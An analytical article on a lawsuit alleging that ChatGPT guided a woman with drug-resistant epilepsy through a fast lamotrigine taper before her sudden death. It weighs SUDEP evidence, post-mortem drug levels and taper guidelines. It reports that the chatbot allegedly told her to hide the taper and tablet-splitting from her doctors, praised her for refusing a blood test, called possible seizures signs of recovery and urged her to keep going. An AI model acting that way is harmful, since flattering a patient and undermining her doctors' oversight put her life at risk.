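The US Food and Drug Administration warned that taking lamotrigine could cause dangerous heart rhythms in people with structural heart disease or a poor blood supply to the heart, after laboratory experiments showed that the drug also acts on sodium channels in the heart. A large European study later found no link between lamotrigine and new problems in the heart's electrical conduction. It also found no increase in deaths from all causes among people who already had heart conditions, although lamotrigine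 users had modestly more deaths recorded as due to epilepsy or unknown causes.

*Risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) with lamotrigine* (Nightscales, Barnard and colleagues, 2023) describes the warning and the European results, then reports a test of whether lamotrigine raised the risk of SUDEP in former monitoring-unit patients. The study compared 101 people who later died of SUDEP with 199 who were still alive. At admission, 33% of those who died and 39% of the others were taking lamotrigine. After adjustment, the risk for lamotrigine users was 0.56 times that of other patients, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.01.

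That result makes a large increase in risk unlikely, but it is a rough measure. The deaths typically came about four years after admission, and roughly a quarter of the lamotrigine users with later records had stopped taking it by the last year of their lives.

*Antiseizure medication and SUDEP*, a 2024 review, lists 11 controlled studies of lamotrigine or carbamazepine, and none of them separately analysed women with idiopathic generalised epilepsy, a form in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. The original suspicion was about women with idiopathic epilepsy, so a small effect in that group is still possible. For most other patients, there is little reason to expect stopping lamotrigine to lower the risk of sudden death.

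## Case reports, post-mortem drug levels and the cause of one death

Population studies can show that missed medication is associated with more deaths, but the Wan lawsuit is about one death. Evidence about individuals comes from case reports, autopsies and blood tests, and each has its own limits.

### What single cases can establish

A case report can show that an event is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the event happens, because doctors rarely publish reports of patients who stopped a drug and came to no harm.

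This evidence is thin for lamotrigine. The US label describes two people with bipolar disorder who had seizures soon after stopping it abruptly, but omits their doses and other medicines. The man who developed a tremor and could no longer feel pleasure had stopped both lamotrigine and valproate in the same four days. Lamotrigine withdrawal is a plausible cause in all three cases, but other causes can't be ruled out in any of them.

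Severe seizures also happen in people who are still taking the drug. *Managing Recurrent Postictal Worsening of Psychosis in Clozapine‐Treated Schizophrenia* describes a woman who was admitted to intensive care with status epilepticus and a lamotrigine level of 3.6 micrograms per millilitre. Her usual dose was 200 mg twice a day, the same daily total as Wan's. She was also taking clozapine, an antipsychotic that can itself cause seizures, and a scan showed her brain had shrunk. If she had stopped lamotrigine a few days earlier, her doctors might well have blamed the withdrawal.

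Wan's own history is more informative, although it concerns a different drug, carbamazepine. According to 新周刊's *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on the complaint, she took 300 mg a day after her diagnosis and had no seizures for three years. She stopped taking it at 17, in the summer before she left for university, but her seizures came back and she had to resume. The article also mentions the strain of living away from home, so the relapse may have had more than one cause.

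Carbamazepine later failed to control her seizures, and doubling the dose to 600 mg made no clear difference and left her exhausted. In 2021 she stopped medication again, giving up a newly prescribed drug within three weeks because of fatigue, poor balance and trouble finding words. These details strengthen the case that her epilepsy was drug-resistant. Her specialist suggested surgery, but she declined because she feared it might harm her thinking.

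### How SUDEP is certified

When someone with epilepsy dies suddenly, a medical examiner looks at the scene, examines the body for injury and disease, and tests for drugs and poisons. Researchers then grade the case as definite or probable sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), depending on whether there was an autopsy. They grade it as possible SUDEP if there is a competing explanation, such as when someone who died in the bath may have drowned.

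If the autopsy behind the medical examiner's finding ruled out other causes, Wan's is a definite case.

"Definite" is easy to misread because it doesn't explain why the death happened on that day. People who died after missing tablets, after a sleepless night or while on full treatment could all receive the same diagnosis. A low drug level isn't part of the definition and doesn't change the category.

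### What a drug level after death can show

Pathologists have often measured antiseizure drug levels in people who died of SUDEP, hoping to learn whether they had been taking their medication, but the results conflict. George and Davis reported in 1998 that low levels were more common among people who died of SUDEP than among those with epilepsy who died of other causes. A year later, Opeskin and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no significant difference.

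A blood level is poor evidence of how someone took a drug because it reflects only the last few days. A person who took every tablet for a year and then missed two days can have the same level as one who rarely took any. A low level can also result from a low prescribed dose or from the body clearing the drug quickly.

Hair can show drug intake over a longer period. It takes up traces of a drug as it grows, at about a centimetre a month, so a laboratory can cut a strand into segments and test each one. In 2006, Williams and colleagues found that drug levels varied more along the hair of people who had died of SUDEP than along the hair of living patients. This suggests that those who died had been taking their drugs erratically. It could also mean that their doctors had been changing the doses, which happens most to people whose seizures are hard to control.

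The studies therefore disagree partly because they measured different things, either how much someone's intake varied over months or whether the drug level was low on the last day. They also used different comparison groups. People who died of other causes may have missed medication too, so a difference is harder to find when comparing with them than with living patients at a clinic.

Drug levels can also change after death. The liver stops clearing the drug, so the half-life no longer applies, but drug stored in the organs can leak into nearby blood. Blood from the heart may then show a higher level than blood from a thigh vein, which is why pathologists prefer to sample the thigh. Levels of some other drugs, including phenytoin, can be lower after death than in life. There are too few lamotrigine cases to correct reliably for these changes.

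### Wan's last weeks

The alleged tapering plan began on 16 January 2026. On 29 January, Wan saw her primary care doctor and declined a blood test of her lamotrigine level. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports her parents' allegation that ChatGPT had advised her before the visit not to disclose the taper and praised her afterwards for refusing the test. The test would have shown how far her level had fallen after 13 days.

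The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) opens with the phone call in early February when she fell silent for a long time. Her father thought the episode was lasting longer than her earlier seizures. She came round, and they agreed to talk again after she had slept. The next day she told ChatGPT that she had heard his voice but had struggled to make out the words, and then could not answer. Her description supports the suspicion of a focal seizure. It lasted about two minutes, well short of the ten-minute threshold for focal status epilepticus.

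In another episode she reported, one of several, she was sitting on the sofa with her computer and then found herself lying in bed, with no memory of the time between. This lapse resembled some of her past seizures, according to 凤凰网科技's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a summary of the Times investigation. ChatGPT reportedly described such an episode as a "low-power mode" before sleep.

The few episodes described in the press don't show that her seizures became more frequent as her dose was withdrawn. 新周刊 reports that the complaint puts her seizures at four to ten a month. If that was her rate on full treatment, she would have had about four to nine between 16 January and 12 February with no change in her dose. Her father's impression that one seizure was unusually long is better evidence of a change, but it is one observation, which he made over the phone while frightened.

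None of the published descriptions mentions a convulsion. This is an important gap because SUDEP is closely tied to convulsions. She could have had one alone and not remembered it.

She sent her last message after 11 p.m. on 11 February, shortly before the estimated date of death.

### Whether the drug level fits the dates

According to the complaint, Wan's lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. Most patients do well at levels within that range, so a level below it does not by itself show that Wan had lost the drug's protection. The measurement can also be used to check the alleged taper without relying on the chat messages.

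The check needs several assumptions. Suppose that:

- her level on 400 mg a day was somewhere within the laboratory range;
- her level was proportional to her dose, and had settled at her last daily dose before she stopped;
- her half-life was 25 hours, and no other medicine changed it;
- the level did not change after she died.

The half-life formula then gives the time the level would take to fall to 0.64 after the last tablet. The second column gives the daily dose that would produce the same level if she had still been taking some lamotrigine.

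| Level on 400 mg a day | Daily dose that would give 0.64 | Time to reach 0.64 after stopping from 100 mg a day | Time to reach 0.64 after stopping from 400 mg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 mg | 6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 8 | 32 mg | 1.7 days | 3.8 days |
| 14 | 18 mg | 2.6 days | 4.6 days |

The accounts disagree about when she was due to stop taking lamotrigine. A 25-day withdrawal starting on 16 January would have ended on about 9 or 10 February, two or three days before her death. 新周刊, citing the complaint, gives the planned date as 12 February, the day she is thought to have died. 凤凰网科技 reports that she had already stopped when she asked about going back on the drug, and that ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day.

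The measured level is compatible with all of these. Someone with a level of 8 on the full dose could have fallen to 0.64 less than two days after stopping from 100 mg a day, or while still taking about 32 mg a day. The level therefore cannot be used to tell whether she had stopped taking the drug completely.

It also leaves her actual doses uncertain. The New York Times reports that during the call in early February, Wan told her father she was splitting tablets to cut her dose by a quarter. Under the plan, her dose should have been much lower by then. She may have been understating the reduction to him. If she was still taking 300 mg, she must have come off the rest within days, faster than planned.

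Errors in the assumptions could easily move the dates. For a person with a level of 8 who stopped taking 100 mg, the estimate is 1.7 days, but it ranges from 19 hours to just over four days across the half-lives of the label's healthy volunteers. If the true level at death was double or half the measured one, the estimate shifts by one half-life, about a day. Her usual level may be unknown unless a doctor measured it before January.

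The conclusion that she was taking much less than 400 mg a day is much safer. Even if the full dose normally kept her level at the bottom of the laboratory range, she would have had to clear the drug almost five times as fast as usual, or lose nearly four-fifths of it after death, to reach the measured level. Even pregnancy typically only doubles or triples clearance.

### Raising the risk and causing the death

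The parents' argument about the cause of death has several parts that support one another. Lamotrigine had helped their daughter, her level at death was very low, and she died within days of the planned end of the taper. In the pooled trials of add-on drugs, patients on effective doses had far fewer sudden deaths than patients on placebo. According to Law360's summary, the complaint even describes lamotrigine as the medication "keeping their daughter alive".

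That phrase is stronger than the evidence supports. Wan had survived a period of near-daily seizures before lamotrigine helped. OpenAI could argue that she had drug-resistant epilepsy, lived alone and still had seizures on 400 mg a day, so she might have died in February even on full treatment. Most people who die of SUDEP have no known lapse in their medication.

This answer is correct as far as it goes, but it does not settle the matter. What counts is how much the taper added to a risk that was already there. If withdrawal multiplied her risk by R, the share of such deaths that would not have happened without it is:

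(R − 1) ÷ R

A doubled risk gives a share of 50%, and a tripled risk gives 67%. If the Swedish odds ratio of 2.8 for non-adherence were causal, the share would be 64%, with a range from 38% to 79%. The formula leaves out deaths that withdrawal merely brought forward, so it can understate the share of deaths to which withdrawal contributed.

Living alone raises the risk both with and without the drug, so it may leave R about the same and give OpenAI's side little support. The effect of active epilepsy on R depends on what kind of seizures Wan was having on full treatment. If she was already having convulsions, her risk was already high, and losing the drug may have raised it only modestly. R could be large if lamotrigine had been suppressing convulsions and leaving her with smaller seizures. Her medical records may show which was the case, and I expect experts on both sides to start there.

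The timing of her death is also weaker evidence than it looks. A sudden death in those particular weeks was very unlikely whether or not she tapered, and only the ratio between the two risks is evidence about the cause. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to 新周刊. Among that many people, some will die by chance soon after changing a drug, and those are the cases that reach the news.

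Under California law, the parents would generally have to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death. There can be more than one such factor, and Wan's epilepsy could be another. The parents would also have to link ChatGPT's replies to the taper and the taper to the death. Wan had stopped medication on her own at 17 and again in 2021, and her father knew that she sometimes changed her doses, which suggests that she might have cut down anyway. But she reportedly asked near the end whether to resume or slow down, and ChatGPT told her to carry on.

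Resuming lamotrigine might have been too late by then, because a person with an average half-life regains only about half the usual level after one day back on 400 mg. The date of that exchange therefore matters, as does any evidence of what she took, such as tablets left in the apartment, pharmacy records, or a lamotrigine level from before January.

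## The taper described in the lawsuit beside professional guidance

The alleged plan was slower than the minimum on lamotrigine's US label but faster than the other main guidance on stopping antiseizure drugs. All of that guidance applies after a decision has been made to stop the drug. According to the lawsuit, no doctor had recommended that Wan taper, KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI* (2026) reports.

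### The schedule and the doses she took

The complaint alleges that GPT-4o generated a plan to cut Wan's dose from 400 mg a day to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January 2026. Wan first asked about reducing the dose by a quarter. According to 凤凰网科技, ChatGPT endorsed the idea in the hours of messages that followed and produced new timetables as she kept asking, with predictions of how her speech would improve.

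The family's lawyer says that ChatGPT adjusted the schedule when Wan had seizures, and WPXI reports the allegation that it later sped up the reductions. It is unclear whether the faster cuts came before or after those seizures. Normal practice after a seizure is to stop reducing the dose or raise it again, so speeding up the cuts at that point would be the opposite.

Wan's job and her permission to work in the United States were both due to end in mid-February, according to IT之家's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. 新周刊 adds that she had become eligible to file for permanent residence a month before Amazon's notice, after waiting three and a half years, but still needed an employer's support to do so. A plan that ended around 10 February fitted those dates, while a three-month taper with the same starting date would have ended in mid-April, too late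 to help with the interviews.

She had probably stopped taking the drug before she died, or believed she had. According to 凤凰网科技, she had already stopped when she asked about resuming it. If so, she stopped by 11 February, when she sent her last message. That date fits a 25-day plan. It also fits the later end date that 新周刊 gives, if the reductions had sped up. The drug level at autopsy can't establish whether she had stopped.

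The doses in between are less certain. If Wan was still taking 300 mg a day in early February, as she told her father, the last part of the taper was much faster than the overall average. Even if the call was on 1 February and she reached zero on 11 February, she came off 300 mg in ten days, an average cut of 30 mg a day, which is slightly faster than the label's minimum taper period allows. But The New York Times reports that she was already following ChatGPT's daily plan by the time of the call, which suggests that she had cut her dose further than she told him.

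### What ChatGPT reportedly told her

The alleged advice to withhold information from Wan's doctors began months before the taper, with a different drug. In May 2025, Wan asked ChatGPT whether a newly prescribed antidepressant would affect her ability to write code. ChatGPT helped her write to her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, to ask for a different drug at a very low dose. Poolos agreed to change the drug but told her the dose she wanted would probably be too low to work.

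Wan showed ChatGPT his answer. According to IT之家, ChatGPT suggested that she accept the 5 mg tablets and privately cut them into quarters. When she asked whether she could do this without telling the doctor, ChatGPT said yes and called it a "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly allow. Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard the term and would not advise patients to do this.

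In the January conversations about lamotrigine, ChatGPT at first suggested that Wan consult a doctor. 凤凰网科技 reports that it gradually shifted from this advice to praising her for managing the drug herself. When Wan said she did not trust doctors, ChatGPT replied that doctors' advice often came from avoiding risk and might not be best for her.

That reply is partly true. Doctors do worry about being blamed for harm, and a doctor who counts seizures may give too little weight to slow speech. Wan similarly told her father that her doctors did not care how side effects affected her life. But the risk her doctors wanted to avoid was mainly a risk to her.

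Her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the taper at her appointment on 29 January and praised her for declining the blood test. If the plan lowered her dose evenly, she was taking about 190 mg a day by then, and the test would have shown roughly half her usual level.

That result might not have alarmed anyone. If her usual level was 8 micrograms per millilitre, for example, half of that would still have been within the laboratory's range, and a doctor without an earlier result for comparison could easily have taken it for normal. The doctor would have learned more from Wan explaining what she was doing than from the test, so the alleged advice to say nothing was probably more harmful than the praise for declining the test.

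Her symptoms apparently began within days. Colliander lists confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her earlier seizures, which ChatGPT explained as her brain readjusting. In 凤凰网科技's more detailed account, ChatGPT said she had trouble reading because control was passing from the drug to her brain. When she had another strange sensation, possibly a seizure, it said she had begun to think about time, death and identity now that she was coming off the drug. After the phone call in which she fell silent, it told her not to worry so much about her health.

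Explanations like these are dangerous because no symptom can count against the plan. If confusion and lost time are taken as signs of recovery, a patient who gets worse has more reason to continue. Some people do feel unwell for a while when they stop a drug, so it was not absurd to suggest that her brain was adjusting. But in someone with active epilepsy, a blank spell during a taper is a possible seizure until a doctor has reason to think otherwise, especially when the patient says it resembles her past seizures.

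When Wan asked whether she should go back on lamotrigine or slow down, ChatGPT reportedly told her to continue without it. Harrison Dupré quotes a reply telling her that even if the day felt hard, her speech was slow and her sleep was poor, "you must persevere". The taper was supposed to fix her slow speech. If her speech was still slow with little or no lamotrigine left, that was evidence against her theory that the drug had caused the problem, although poor sleep or seizures could also have slowed her speech by then.

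In her last message, she asked about a pain in her head. Colliander reports that ChatGPT told her it was not dangerous.

Journalists chose these passages from a very large record. The New York Times obtained Wan's full chat history from February 2023 onwards, and in 2025 she was sending more than 1,500 messages a week. Some replies did direct her to doctors, but she voiced concern at least 158 times, so it is hard to dismiss the quoted replies as a few unlucky ones. Her repeated questions also suggest that she was undecided and that a different answer might have changed what she did.

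### How fast guidance says to go

The US label for Lamictal warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures in people with epilepsy. According to EconoTimes's summary of the 2025 version, the label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, by about half each week, unless safety concerns require a faster withdrawal. The usual example is a serious rash. The UK product information also calls for a gradual reduction over two weeks.

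Guidelines for epilepsy specialists recommend a slower taper. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets standards for the health service in England, published its current epilepsy guideline in 2022. It advises withdrawing most antiseizure drugs over at least three months, and benzodiazepines and barbiturates over a longer period.

In 2021, the American Academy of Neurology issued an advisory on drug withdrawal in patients who no longer have seizures. For children, it limits dose reductions to 25% every 10 to 14 days. The Academy found that children who tapered at that pace probably did about as well as those who took two months over each 25% step. The advisory sets no such limit for adults, so applying the children's figure to Wan is only a rough comparison.

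The table converts each of these into an average daily reduction from 400 mg to compare their speeds. It is not a tapering schedule, and any change to an antiseizure drug is a decision for the prescriber.

| Schedule | Time from 400 mg to zero | Average reduction per day | Share of starting dose per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US label, fastest routine withdrawal | 14 days | 29 mg | 7% |
| Alleged plan | about 25 days | 16 mg | 4% |
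| Academy, fastest pace for children | 40 to 56 days | 7 to 10 mg | 2% to 2.5% |
| NICE, shortest usual taper | about 90 days | 4 mg | 1% |

The Academy row is based on the patient staying at each dose, including the first, for the full 10 to 14 days. If the first cut comes on day one, the patient reaches zero after 30 to 42 days, which is still longer than the alleged plan.

The alleged 25-day plan took almost twice as long as the label's 14-day minimum and less than a third as long as NICE's. OpenAI could fairly point out that a patient following the manufacturer's minimum would have come off the drug sooner than Wan did. Anyone who calls the plan reckless purely because of its speed has to explain why the label allows a faster taper.

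The label's minimum is shorter partly because it has to cover everyone who takes lamotrigine, including people with bipolar disorder, side effects or another antiseizure drug already in use. "At least two weeks" is a lower limit for all of them, and the doctor decides who needs longer. NICE and the Academy were writing about a patient who is doing well and has no reason to hurry, for whom staying on the drug a few more months has little downside.

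The few trials that compared fast and slow tapers can't show which pace is right, because they were small and enrolled only people without recent seizures. Three months is therefore more a cautious convention than a measured threshold, and trials have not proved that a 25-day taper is dangerous.

Blood levels also give little reason to prefer one schedule over another. When a dose falls steadily, the blood level lags behind it by the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 36 hours for a 25-hour half-life. At the alleged average reduction of 16 mg a day, Wan's level would have matched a dose only about 24 mg higher than the one she was taking. The gap would be about 43 mg at the label's pace and about 7 mg at NICE's. The level falls roughly with the dose on all of these schedules, so the main benefit of a slower one is still the extra time to notice trouble.

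The average also does not show the size of each reduction. Halving the dose on the first day of the label's schedule cuts it by 200 mg at once, while a daily plan may never cut it by more than 20 mg in a day. The published accounts do not give Wan's alleged dose for each day, and if the schedule did speed up, the reductions in its last week could have been much steeper than the table suggests.

### Whether she should have stopped at all

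NICE and the Academy both discuss withdrawal for people who have been free of seizures, usually for at least two years. According to the complaint, Wan was having four to ten seizures a month, so neither guideline recommends withdrawal for someone in her position, even on the slower 90-day schedule in the table.

Poolos was criticising the decision to stop the drug more than the pace of the taper when he said that taking away a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice. In law, malpractice means care that falls below what a reasonably competent professional would provide and that harms the patient. Poolos was applying the standard for doctors. Whether any such standard applies to a chatbot is one of the questions her parents want the court to decide.

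Poolos was treating Wan and may well become a witness, so he is not a detached commentator. A court would normally also hear from neurologists who had never met her, and the professionals quoted so far mostly addressed the advice to split tablets in secret. Still, his view is ordinary, because a neurologist would need a strong reason, such as a dangerous side effect or a better drug to replace it, to take away a drug that was working so well.

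Wan's own treatment history may show how she would respond to lower doses better than any guideline could. 凤凰网科技 reports that about a year before the layoff, her seizures fell to a few a month as her doctors gradually raised the dose of her new drug. If that drug was lamotrigine, she had already spent time on 100 mg, 200 mg and 300 mg a day. Clinic notes or a seizure diary from those months would show roughly how often she had seizures at each dose. The comparison is imperfect, because epilepsy changes and she may have been taking other drugs then. Still, someone planning a reduction would check those records first, and experts in the lawsuit probably will too.

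OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that newer models are better at asking for missing background information. Asking would matter a great deal here, because two people could both ask "how fast can I stop?" when the same 25-day schedule would be merely fast for one, who has had no seizures for five years, and indefensible for the other, who had one last week.

Adults are also free to refuse a medicine, and some patients stop against all advice. When a patient has made up her mind, a doctor who only says no may lose the chance to make stopping safer. Many doctors would then agree to a smaller or slower reduction, with precautions, while making clear that they do not recommend it. This is the best argument for discussing a taper with someone like Wan, but it applies only if the doctor knows about the plan, so it does not support one that she hid.

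### What supervision would have added

Patients normally reach a full dose of another drug before stopping one that works, as in the conversion-to-monotherapy trials. By the last days of the alleged plan, lamotrigine would have given Wan little or no protection, and no account of the plan includes a replacement.

A doctor would also have agreed with Wan in advance on what should stop the taper. Under NICE's guidance, a patient whose seizures return reverses the last reduction and seeks specialist advice. One seizure is enough for someone who has been well for years, but Wan expected seizures every month, so she would have needed a rule based on how many she had and what they were like.

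Counting seizures is harder than it sounds. Suppose she averaged seven every four weeks, the middle of the range in the complaint, and they came at random. Suppose she also decided to raise the dose again after any week with three or more.

- With no change in her epilepsy, about one week in four would set off a false alarm.
- If her seizures doubled, about one week in three would still have two or fewer, and she would miss the change.

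A count over four weeks is more reliable. If Wan had treated 11 or more seizures in that time as a warning, she would have had a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed a doubling about 18% of the time. She would therefore have needed about four weeks at a single dose to judge whether her seizures were becoming more frequent, but the entire alleged plan took less time than that. She would probably have needed even longer, because real seizures cluster and she might not have remembered some of hers.

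A new type of seizure matters even if it happens once. For example, one convulsion in someone who does not usually have them would be reason enough to stop the taper and get help that day.

Timing also affected how easily Wan could have returned to 400 mg. Her symptoms apparently began within days, and on an even schedule she would still have been taking 320 mg after five days. Going back to 400 mg then would have been a small increase. By the time she asked about resuming, she was reportedly at zero. If she had been off the drug for only a day or two, she was probably still within the period of about five days after which, according to the label, it should be restarted slowly. A doctor could have acted on her question immediately, and this was the last point at which going back would have been fairly simple.

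Blood tests would have been useful if they had started before the first dose cut. A doctor can compare later results with a level taken on the full dose, and use it to see whether the patient clears the drug unusually fast. Her doctor could have learned much less from a single test in the middle of a secret taper.

A doctor could have prescribed a rescue medicine, but another person usually has to give it, and Wan lived alone. She would have needed someone to stay with her, at least at night and during the last steps of the taper, when protection was lowest. A wearable alarm that detects convulsions and calls a contact could have helped a little, but only if the contact was close enough to arrive within minutes, and her parents were in China.

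Advice about withdrawal usually covers driving. British patients, for example, are told not to drive while they are coming off treatment or for six months afterwards. Wan was having several seizures a month and rarely left her apartment, so driving mattered less for her than bathing, using stairs and cooking, when a seizure can also kill.

### What a doctor could have offered for slow speech

Wan's complaint about her speech deserved a proper investigation, starting with whether lamotrigine was responsible. A doctor would ask whether the trouble began when the dose went up and whether it was worse in the few hours after a tablet, when the drug's level in the blood peaks. A recording of her brain waves could have shown whether small seizures were interrupting her speech. The antidepressant, poor sleep and anxiety about losing her job were also possible causes. Formal tests of memory and word-finding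 would have given a baseline for judging any change.

If the symptoms worsened after each dose, spreading out the same daily amount might have helped. With a 25-hour half-life, and assuming instant absorption, a single daily dose produces a peak level almost twice the lowest level (2^(24/25) ≈ 1.95). Splitting it into two doses 12 hours apart lowers the ratio to about 1.4. Extended-release tablets also flatten the peaks. Spreading out the dose would have done little for Wan if she was already taking her tablets twice a day or if her speech was equally slow all day.

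The next possibility is a small reduction. Neurologists sometimes accept a few more seizures in exchange for fewer side effects, though Poolos said he would not have done so here. Wan's original idea of going from 400 mg to 300 mg was much closer to this than the plan she allegedly ended up with. Under supervision, she could have stayed at 300 mg for a month or more while someone counted her seizures and repeated the speech tests. If her speech did not improve, she would have learned that the drug was probably not the main problem while still taking three-quarters of her dose.

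Switching drugs is slow and may not help. Lamotrigine is among the antiseizure drugs least likely to impair thinking, and some alternatives are considerably worse, particularly topiramate, which is known for making it hard to find words. Wan had already tried several drugs without success, so a new one might have left her with more seizures and no better speech. Her doctors could have discussed surgery with her again or considered an implanted device that stimulates a nerve or part of the brain, but none of this could have been finished by mid-February.

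The quickest ways to make the interviews easier would have left Wan's drug unchanged. American law generally requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for job applicants with disabilities, and Wan could have asked for extra time, written questions or a break. Her doctor could have supported the request with a letter that did not name her condition, which she could have had within days. A speech therapist could have worked with her on what to do when she could not find a word.
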